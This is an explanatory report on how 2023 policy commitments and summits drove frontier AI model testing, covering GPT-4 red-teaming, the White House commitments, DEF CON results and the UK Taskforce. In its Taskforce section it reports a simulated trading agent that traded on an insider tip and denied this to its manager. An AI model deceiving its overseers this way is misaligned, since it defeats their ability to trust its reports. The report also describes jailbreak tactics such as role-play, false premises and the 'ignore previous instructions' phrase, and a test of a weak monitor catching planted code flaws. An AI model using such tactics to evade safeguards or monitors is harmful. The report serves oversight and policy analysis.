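# How the 2023 AI policy commitments and summits created demand for frontier model testing

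## Frontier model testing before July 2023

Frontier model testing examines the most capable general-purpose AI models for abilities or behavior that could cause serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack or with building a weapon. Developers test their own models, and some also give access to academics, nonprofits, contractors and, since 2023, government bodies. Until the summer of 2023, outside testing was small in scale, voluntary and arranged privately between developers and the testers they chose. Over the following months, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce began work, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and governments met company executives at a summit at Bletchley Park. By the end of the year, governments expected leading developers to test models before release, though the methods were still new and people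 used the terms loosely.

### The terms, and one chatbot

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the most capable of its time. There is no agreed way to measure where the frontier begins. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as those that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The paper acknowledges that calculating this average would require many judgement calls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as models no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of tests. A close imitation of a leading model would probably meet the 2026 definition but not the 2023 one. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in March 2023, has long since stopped meeting either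 definition.

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot and wants to know whether it would help someone attack a hospital's computer network.

The easiest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The company could give the chatbot a few hundred multiple-choice questions about network security and count the right answers. OpenAI reported many such results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. A known weakness of benchmarks is that the questions may already be in the training data. OpenAI found that about a quarter of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was in GPT-4's training data, but leaving those problems out lowered its score only from 67.0% to 65.6%.

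Interpreting a score is harder. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates performance, the result on a particular test, from capability, the underlying ability that produces the result. A system that scores 80% is probably more capable than one that scores 50%, but if the questions were easy, neither may be very capable. A chatbot could do very well on the security quiz and still be unable to break into anything.

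A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, and in this field mostly of abilities that could cause serious harm. Shevlane and colleagues divided the ability to carry out a cyberattack into finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making sensible decisions once inside a network, and evading detection. An evaluator might build a mock hospital network, give the model the tools a hacker would have, and see how far it gets. Because the aim is to find the most the model can do, much of the work is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and extra training to bring out its full ability. If the model refuses a task, the evaluator does not count that as a pass, but looks for a way around the refusal or asks the company for a version without the safeguards.

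In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview about her team's work on the model, Beth Barnes gave an example of a task that GPT-4 could describe but not carry out correctly. When asked to run a phishing campaign, it could lay out the steps in some detail. But it took them in the wrong order, with the email going out before the fake website existed, an error that a quiz on phishing would not have revealed.

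Shevlane and colleagues used the term "alignment evaluations" for tests of whether a model is inclined to cause harm, as distinct from whether it can. They expected these to be the hardest evaluations to build. Barnes's team had mostly postponed alignment evaluations and was still working mainly on capability evaluations when she appeared on the AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024).

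Red-teaming is an adversarial search for flaws, harmful outputs or misuse in a model or system. For example, a red-teamer might ask a chatbot for an email that will trick a hospital clerk and, if the chatbot refuses, claim to be running staff training or split the request into innocent-looking pieces. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes red-teaming as a way to catch emerging risks that benchmarks cannot measure directly. The framework also has the red team attack each safeguard separately. Red-teaming produces a list of attacks that worked. An empty list is hard to interpret, because the chatbot may be robust or the red team may have run out of time or ideas.

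In practice, red teaming and capability evaluation overlapped. OpenAI called nearly all its outside testing of GPT-4 "red teaming", including capability evaluations by contracted security experts. The experts found that the model could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but did poorly at building exploits for them. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the label caused confusion and said it was working toward clearer terms, partly to avoid false assurances. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) later defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which is broad enough to cover almost any serious test.

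An audit examines the company as much as the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. If the company says its chatbot will not help hackers, the auditor asks who tested that, on which version, whether customers are getting the same version, and what happened to any bad results. Much of this can be done without talking to the chatbot, but it requires a standard to audit against. In June 2023 Barnes said her team was still trying to draft one. Shevlane and colleagues used "audit" more narrowly, to mean an independent evaluation that informs a decision to release or train a model. As late as August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*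 (2026) described the field as "developing but still immature".

### Who was testing in early 2023

GPT-4 is the best-documented case. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month, and released it in March 2023. More than 50 people from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare tested early versions and versions whose safeguards were still in development. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Heather Frase of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, tested how useful the model could be to criminals.

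This effort was modest compared with what came later. Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those who spoke to the Financial Times earned about $100 an hour, according to Information Age's *Capability testing of GPT-4 revealed, as EU regulatory pressure persists*. For 50 people, that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours, or at most about one person's working year. Paying everyone that rate would have cost perhaps $50,000 to $200,000. OpenAI wrote that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation and that its choice of testers leaned toward highly educated people with ties to English-speaking, Western countries. Another tester, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that this kind of testing had to go further.

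One outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Barnes led the evaluations team, examined whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously. This meant starting on a cloud server with a little money, earning more, setting up copies of itself and keeping itself going. The team wrote a program that let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. A human acted as its web browser by following the model's commands. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), so staff sometimes corrected mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove, or picked the best of several outputs.

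In the most searching outside test of GPT-4 before its release, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself. But ARC had access only to earlier versions, which were limited partly by how much input they could handle and how well they solved problems. The released version improved on both. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune and test the final model.

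There was little other testing of this kind. ARC had also run its evaluation on Claude, from the rival company Anthropic, and Google DeepMind was studying whether its models could manipulate people in conversation. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the full account of the ARC team's methods, has 13 authors. The team later became a separate nonprofit, METR, whose *Evaluation reports* list 11 publications between September 2024 and November 2025, eight of them in partnership with the developer.

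In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues judged that very few existing evaluations deliberately targeted extreme risks and that the supply of outside evaluators and auditors was "under-developed". The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, many of the organizations doing the testing. They nevertheless recommended that policymakers make external audits mandatory for highly capable general-purpose systems, which would have required much more auditing capacity than existed.

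### Timeline, May to December 2023

- May: The G7 group of industrial democracies announced the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint effort on AI rules, as VentureBeat later recounted.
- May: Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*.
- 21 July: The White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies.
- 26 July: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.
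- 1 August: ARC Evals, the ARC team, announced its first public report on the forum LessWrong and called the work a pilot study.
- 10–13 August: Visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas tried to break several companies' chatbots in a public red-teaming event.
- 7 September: Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce published its first progress report.
- 7 September: The G7's digital ministers issued a statement on which the G7 leaders (2023) built in October.
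- September: OpenAI invited applications to a paid red-teaming network, open until 1 December according to The Decoder.
- 30 October: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- 30 October: The G7 leaders issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.
- 1–2 November: Governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park.
- December: ARC Evals, by now independent of ARC, published under its new name, METR.
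- 9 December: EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act.

### What "demand for testing" means

Demand for testing can mean a stated expectation that testing will happen, legal or political consequences for not testing, or money for testers. These need not arise together, so it is imprecise to say that policy created the demand, even though many of the dates fall after July 2023.

Public calls for developers to test their models began before July 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (2023) describes a March open letter, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that called for shared protocols and independent oversight to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The G7 code, which came from governments, was more detailed. In it, G7 leaders called for internal and independent external testing,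 by methods such as red-teaming, at several points in a system's life and particularly before deployment. They named offensive cyber capabilities and self-replicating models among the risks to look for. They described the code as voluntary guidance and left each jurisdiction to apply it in its own way.

A developer that skips testing could face legal or political consequences, such as a fine, a blocked release, a lost public contract or an unpleasant hearing in front of legislators. OpenAI faced very little of this in March 2023, and no AI-specific law in the United States would have stopped it from releasing GPT-4 without outside testing. Brundage and colleagues identify some possible sources of legal or political pressure, including public procurement and the risk that a court later finds a company negligent. They also mention insurers, some of whom exclude harms from AI. An insurer's exclusion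 is a commercial pressure, and becomes a legal or political one only where a statute or a government buyer requires the cover. Brundage and colleagues were still asking for clearer and stronger incentives in January 2026, which suggests that they thought the existing ones were weak.

Money for testers, whether from fees, grants or a public budget, is the easiest of the three to observe, and it matters who provides it. OpenAI paid many of GPT-4's testers itself. It also paid members of its later network, who had to accept non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such financial ties, and they want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

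Governments can say for years that they expect testing without setting a penalty or a budget for it. A legal duty to test may bring outside evaluators no income if developers can use their own staff. In the case of GPT-4, testers received money before any of the policy steps of late 2023.

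## Red-teaming: what companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team new models.

### The promises about testing

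In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies committed to internal and external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. For all major public releases of new models within scope, they would develop a detailed red-teaming regime that drew on independent experts. They would give significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making a weapon easier to design or acquire
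- cyber capabilities, such as helping someone find or exploit a vulnerability
- the effects of tool use and interaction with other systems, including control of physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

These areas require very different work. A volunteer can look for bias by typing questions into a chatbot for an afternoon, but testing for self-replication takes purpose-built software, as the ARC team's work on GPT-4 had shown. Although testing for self-replication is a capability evaluation, the White House classed it as red-teaming, as OpenAI had in March.

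In the same paragraph of the text, the companies acknowledge that model evaluations, including red-teaming, are "an open area of scientific inquiry", and they promise to advance the research as well as do the testing. This was candid, but without an accepted method that companies had to follow, it was hard to show that one had broken its promise.

In a separate commitment, companies agreed to publish reports on significant new releases within scope, including their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment. Each company could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if it judged that disclosing them would be irresponsible. The document's introduction describes a broader duty to test systems before releasing them to the public, submit them to external testing and publish the results, with no exception for sensitive findings.

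The companies also committed to offering bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses, recognizing that some would remain even after robust red-teaming. They agreed to set up or join a forum to develop shared standards, including for red-teaming.

### Which models the promises covered

In July the White House limited the commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", giving as examples models more powerful than any then released. The released models it listed were therefore not covered. They included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

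"Current" could refer to July 2023 or to the time a new model is released. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, which even cheap models exceed by late 2026. If it refers to the time of release, the commitment covers only models that are more powerful than every rival's best, so a company whose models always come second would never have to test them.

The second reading would have made the commitments nearly meaningless for most of the companies that signed in September, which is probably why the White House changed the clause. *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the White House's September text, uses each signatory's own most advanced model as the point of comparison. It is unclear whether this wording also replaced the July version for the first seven signatories.

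Two releases from December 2024 show the difference. OpenAI's o1 was a flagship model trained to reason at length before answering. Microsoft's Phi-4 was a small model, strong in mathematics for its size but well behind the best models at the time.

| Release | July wording, frontier fixed at July 2023 | July wording, moving frontier | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
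| Microsoft Phi-4 | Doubtful | Not covered | Probably covered |

Phi-4 is doubtful in the first column because nobody defined "overall more powerful", and a small model can beat GPT-4 at mathematics while knowing less about most other things. The September wording probably covers it because it was arguably the best model Microsoft had built itself, as opposed to the OpenAI models it sold. A cut-down version of a company's own flagship falls outside the September wording too. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024 as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4o, is an example. Many people use such models, and the companies had not promised to red-team them.

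The September text was looser in other ways. Companies had to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This was sensible for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to replicate itself. But each company decides which risks are relevant, and it may need to test for a risk to find out. The White House also added that companies would red-team and share information in line with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations.

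### What the text left undefined

On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) pointed out in an Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House's statement described security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", but it set no minimum share for those experts and did not define "independent". An academic under a non-disclosure agreement could count, as could a contractor that earned most of its income from the developer.

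The White House did not specify how much testing was enough. A company could hire one biologist for a day or fifty specialists for six months and either way claim to have drawn on independent domain experts. The phrase "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" suggests testing closer to the second, but it sets no standard that an outsider could measure.

The largest omission was what companies would do if a model failed testing. They had not agreed on a level of risk at which they would delay a release, nor promised to fix the problems testers found or to test again afterward. If a red team found that a new model gave real help to someone building a weapon, releasing it anyway would have violated the spirit of the introduction, which said companies had a duty to make products safe before the public gets them. But the company could still have kept the specific commitments on red-teaming and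 reporting, and withheld the details as too dangerous to publish.

### The public test at DEF CON

Three weeks after the announcement, more than 2,000 people tried external red-teaming at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas. Plans for the event predated the commitments. In March 2023, Sven Cattell, who founded the conference's AI Village, and Austin Carson, president of the nonprofit SeedAI, helped lead a workshop in Texas where community college students tried to hack an AI model. According to Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023), the workshop caught the attention of government officials, and conversations grew into a plan to test chatbots against the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on issues such as privacy and discrimination.

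The administration announced the event in May, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy helped design the challenges. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an official account from that office, linked the event to the companies' promise of external testing by independent experts. The administration's involvement was needed to persuade the companies to participate, according to *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, CyberScoop's report from the conference floor.

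Participants had 50 minutes to attack chatbots without being told who had made them. They picked from 21 challenges, submitted the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and earned points when the judges agreed. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

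The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides put the rate at 45%, which does not match these totals.)

The organizers released a fuller report in April 2024. The success rates below come from *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*, a Washington Post article that ITPro Today reprinted.

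| Challenge | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Get the model to do mathematics wrongly | 76% |
| Get it to assert that an invented place exists | 61% |
| Get it to invent or misstate a US law | 45% |
| Show that it overcorrects for a minority group | 40% |
| Get it to call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Get it to excuse human rights violations | 20% |

Starting from a false premise worked best. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, and the chatbot described the country's large ore reserves. The old trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. The evidence on role-play is mixed. The Washington Post article described the chatbots as largely resistant to familiar versions, such as pretending to be a kindly grandmother. OODA Loop's *Findings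 from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which summarizes the organizers' report, lists role-play and requests for a story among the most successful strategies.

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from these results. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) presented them as evidence that people trying to get around the safeguards were winning, while the Washington Post article concluded that chatbots were "actually rather hard to trick" into breaking their rules, though easy to lead into error. The percentages don't show which is right, because participants submitted only the conversations they thought good enough. A 20% success rate means that the judges accepted a fifth of those submissions, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots would excuse human rights violations if many people asked them to.

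The judges also had trouble. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and the experts disagreed about whether this was a failure. "Red teaming as it applies to LLMs is super poorly defined," Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at Cohere, told CyberScoop.

The event was a limited test of what the companies had promised. None of the 21 challenges concerned weapons or self-replication. In the ones closest to cyber risk, participants tried to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or make the user an administrator at an imaginary company. These challenges tested the chatbot's own security, but the commitment was mainly about whether a chatbot could help people attack others. Many of the models were already on the market, so they fell outside the July commitments, which covered models more powerful than the current frontier.

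It was also impossible to rank the companies. The published data did not identify the developer behind each response, and some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra filters. Cattell said the agreements with the companies were more constraining than he would have liked. The event did show that thousands of people with no special training could quickly find faults, mostly everyday ones.

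For the second event, in 2024, the organizers changed the focus to how to report flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). Participants used Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Safety Institute. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They earned cash if they persuaded a panel from OLMo's safety program that the model's public documentation needed changing. This gave a failed test a definite consequence, which the White House commitments had not done. But CSET still saw open questions about how to red-team and what red-teaming could do for safety.

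### Did the companies comply?

A year after the companies made the commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, although the commitments name it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which it said could be considered a precursor.

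Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. If the account is right, OpenAI did little to honor the spirit of its promise, but it is hard to identify a specific term it broke, since the White House had set no minimum length for testing.

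In the most thorough assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these measured whether a company did red-teaming internally, whether it did so externally, and whether it covered all the named risk areas. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got the point if these publications showed that it had done what the indicator required.

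Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers call 75.6% substantial agreement. But on yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

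The average score was 53.3% in the results section of the published version, though its abstract gives 54% and an earlier preprint gave 52.3%. In the published version, OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where 11 companies scored zero. The second-weakest was bounties and other rewards for outside reporting, where the average was 34.4%.

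Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming across all the named risk areas. In the preprint's appendix, where the researchers explain every score, the other large developers had similar gaps. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta had red-teamed for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Google's published red-teaming did not cover tool use, and Microsoft's testing framework did not cover self-replication. These two areas were the hardest to test by typing questions into a chatbot. The points for OpenAI and Anthropic also depended on some interpretation. The explanation for Anthropic's point mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-replication, although elsewhere in the appendix the researchers credit Anthropic with publishing evaluations of autonomous replication.

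Amazon, Google and Meta published safety evaluations and described their red-teaming, but they lost the point for adversarial testing because they did not publish the red-teaming results. Microsoft published red-teaming results for Phi-4 but lost the point for safety evaluations because it reported nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

### What a score based on disclosure can show

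A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though the company may still have acted on the commitment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights, but it has less reason to hide that it hired outside testers.

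A point does not guarantee quality either. In the appendix's scores for external red-teaming, IBM and Inflection did not get the point because they gave too little detail about the work. IBM had hired a third-party company to red-team its Granite model, and Inflection said it had commissioned outside experts. Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI all got the point, and the only reason given is that they took part in the DEF CON event, a weekend of public attacks on an anonymous chatbot. The private exercises may have been much more serious than that event.

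The overall averages also include points that required no effort. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically received all four points for watermarking and tracing generated content. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Inflection scored 11 out of 30, and five of those points came from these two sources.

The scope clause also complicates the scoring. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, which fits the September wording. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had signed the July version, and Amazon's Nova, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 were probably not ahead of the whole industry at the end of 2024. If the frontier is taken to move as the industry advances, these companies could argue that they never promised to red-team those models. The text allows that defense, though it would be legalistic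 and do nothing for public trust.

So the study is best read as a measure of what an informed outsider could verify. The low scores are damaging because a commitment to the public is worth much less if researchers who have read hundreds of documents cannot tell whether a company has kept it. The study cannot show how good the tests were, or whether the companies would have run them without the commitments.

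The companies' own claims did not reliably show whether they had kept their commitments. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers required more than public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to a bug bounty but did not say whether the program covered its AI systems.

### The case for voluntary commitments

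Defenders of the White House's approach point out that it was quick. Executives met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May 2023, and seven companies had agreed to a text by late July, when Congress was only beginning to consider legislation. The White House presented the commitments as a first step toward binding rules, and the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Several people told Transformer that the approach had let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action.

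Voluntary commitments are also flexible. Wang and colleagues list some of the advantages: companies can try different approaches, aim at something other than minimizing their legal risk, and follow one set of practices across several countries. This flexibility matters because the field has no settled methods. A law passed in July 2023 that prescribed particular tests might have kept companies running them after they were out of date.

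Wang and colleagues also note that the commitments were not undone when the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Companies had made the commitments, so they did not lapse when the presidency changed hands.

The argument from flexibility is convincing for testing methods but much weaker for the other omissions. Without waiting for the science to develop, the White House could have asked each company who had tested its model, for how long, and what the company had changed as a result. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, and suggest a public report six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page matching each of its commitments to what it had done, so such reporting cannot be too burdensome. Chris Painter of METR wanted more than disclosure. "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth,"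 he told Transformer.

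## Independent testing: the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

The White House let each company decide who counted as an independent expert, whereas the British government hired its own testers. In its first progress report, on 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests to avoid the risk of "AI companies marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, used the same phrase at the end of the Bletchley Park summit.

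AI companies may be too lenient when they test their own models. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when no other significant company offered a comparable chatbot, but that commercial pressure to release its next model early would be very large (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

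A neutral tester is less tempted than a developer to judge a model leniently. Others can check the tester's results only to the extent that it publishes them, and the Taskforce's successor kept much of its work confidential.

### From growth fund to testing team

The Taskforce was first planned as a way to promote AI rather than test it. In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go to infrastructure and public service procurement, with the aim of building "sovereign" national capabilities and spreading the technology through the economy. Safety was part of the plan, largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

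The emphasis changed in June, when ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual State of AI report, as chair, and safety research became a key focus in the months before the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

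When he arrived, the department that housed the Taskforce had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April. The Taskforce measured its growth by adding up its researchers' years of frontier AI experience. The figures below come from its first report, the second (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) and the third (Hogarth, 2024, in *AI Safety Institute*).

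| Date | Combined experience of the research team | Partner organizations |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | None announced |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 years | 6 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 years | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 168 years | Over 20 |

Total years of experience is an odd measure. One professor with 15 years in the field adds as much as five researchers with three years each, like Rajkumar, and the total doesn't show whether the team can build a working test. In February 2024 the team had about two dozen researchers, with an average of around seven years each, which is respectable in a young field. Growth had slowed sharply after the summit, and David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, two of the academics and specialists the Taskforce had announced in the autumn, had moved on to other work.

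Hogarth called recruitment the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in October. Many recruits came from the companies whose models they would test, including DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The partners and what they showed at the summit

With so few staff, the Taskforce needed outside help. It announced six partners in September, three more in October, whose tasks appear in Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry members for research*, and two just before the summit:

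- ARC Evals, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-4, was to assess risks just beyond the frontier, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and the think tank RAND.
- Trail of Bits, a security firm, was to study how frontier models affect cyber risk.
- The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, was to develop evaluations of social effects.
- The Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, was to connect the Taskforce with other scientists.
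- Faculty, an AI consultancy, was to find out how much a language model could help a novice with bad intentions.
- Gryphon Scientific, a research consultancy, was to examine whether models could speed up work in the life sciences.
- Advai, a British company, specialized in finding weaknesses in AI systems.
- Apollo Research was to study loss of human control, including deceptive behavior by models.
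- OpenMined, a nonprofit, was to build software for sharing access to models and data.

On 1 November the team presented ten-minute demonstrations at Bletchley Park on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later described the research behind them.

Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and copying out data, and scored language models against expert performance on each. It found that the models available at the time might make a novice faster or more capable at a limited number of tasks. The scores were based on expert judgment, with no comparison group of people working without a model, so they could not measure how much difference a model made.

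In the work with Faculty, basic prompts broke a model's safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated attacks took only a couple of hours. The government's own researchers asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. They also had a model give careers advice to fictional teenagers. It recommended that a teenager interested in French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, but 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

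Three partners contributed material on autonomous systems. ARC Evals showed an AI agent instructed to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted an email, but could not finish setting up an email account and a fake university website, a weakness much like the one Barnes had described in GPT-4. Apollo gave a simulated trading agent an insider tip and told it that the company was in danger of bankruptcy. The agent traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently denied having it when its manager asked. Redwood had one model plant vulnerabilities in code and a weaker model look for them, and the weaker model missed them about half the time.

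The institute acknowledged that these were not robust evaluations. Apollo's result came from a single invented scenario, and Emran Mian, a senior official in the department, told MPs that much of the work had not been peer-reviewed. The demonstrations also had a political purpose, as the Taskforce had said in October that it hoped they would raise awareness of frontier risks and of the need for coordinated action. A government hosting a summit on AI risk has a reason to prefer striking results, even if no company is paying for them.

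On 2 November the government turned the Taskforce into the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). Hogarth remained chair, and ministers promised to continue the funding until the end of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed the money. The department kept the rest of the original mission, which was to find uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. The testers therefore no longer had to promote AI, though they still worked for a department that did. The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release one.

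### Independent in what respect?

The institute described itself as "an independent evaluator". Testers' independence can depend on who pays them, who controls their access to the model, who chooses the tests and who decides what to publish. They can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

UK AISI was most independent in its funding, which came from taxpayers, so no developer could cut its budget. But the department was considering secondments from AI companies to keep the institute up to date. Seconded employees would test models while expecting to return to jobs in the industry.

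Access was the weakest point because it depended on companies' voluntary promises. Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government had not asked for model weights. Clifford's principle was that testers needed at least the kind of access the public would have, so a chat window was enough for a chatbot, but they needed the full model if the developer planned to give it away. This makes sense for testing misuse by ordinary customers. However, *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, argued that it is very hard to know whether a model has unforeseen capabilities without information about its training data. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer has one version tested and later puts a different one into its products.

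The institute had more control over its methods. It chose which risks to test for and kept the details of its tests secret so that developers could not prepare their models for them. Clifford said its agreements also provided for "logging-free access", under which companies would not use the testers' inputs in future models. Even so, many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that existing practices served companies better than they served the public or regulators. Testers who are free to choose any method may still use methods that companies developed for their own purposes.

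The institute planned to publish only some of its results and to restrict proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. There are good reasons to withhold instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards, but it is less clear why commercial confidentiality should limit what the public learns about a product's risks.

### A nonprofit, a contractor and a government

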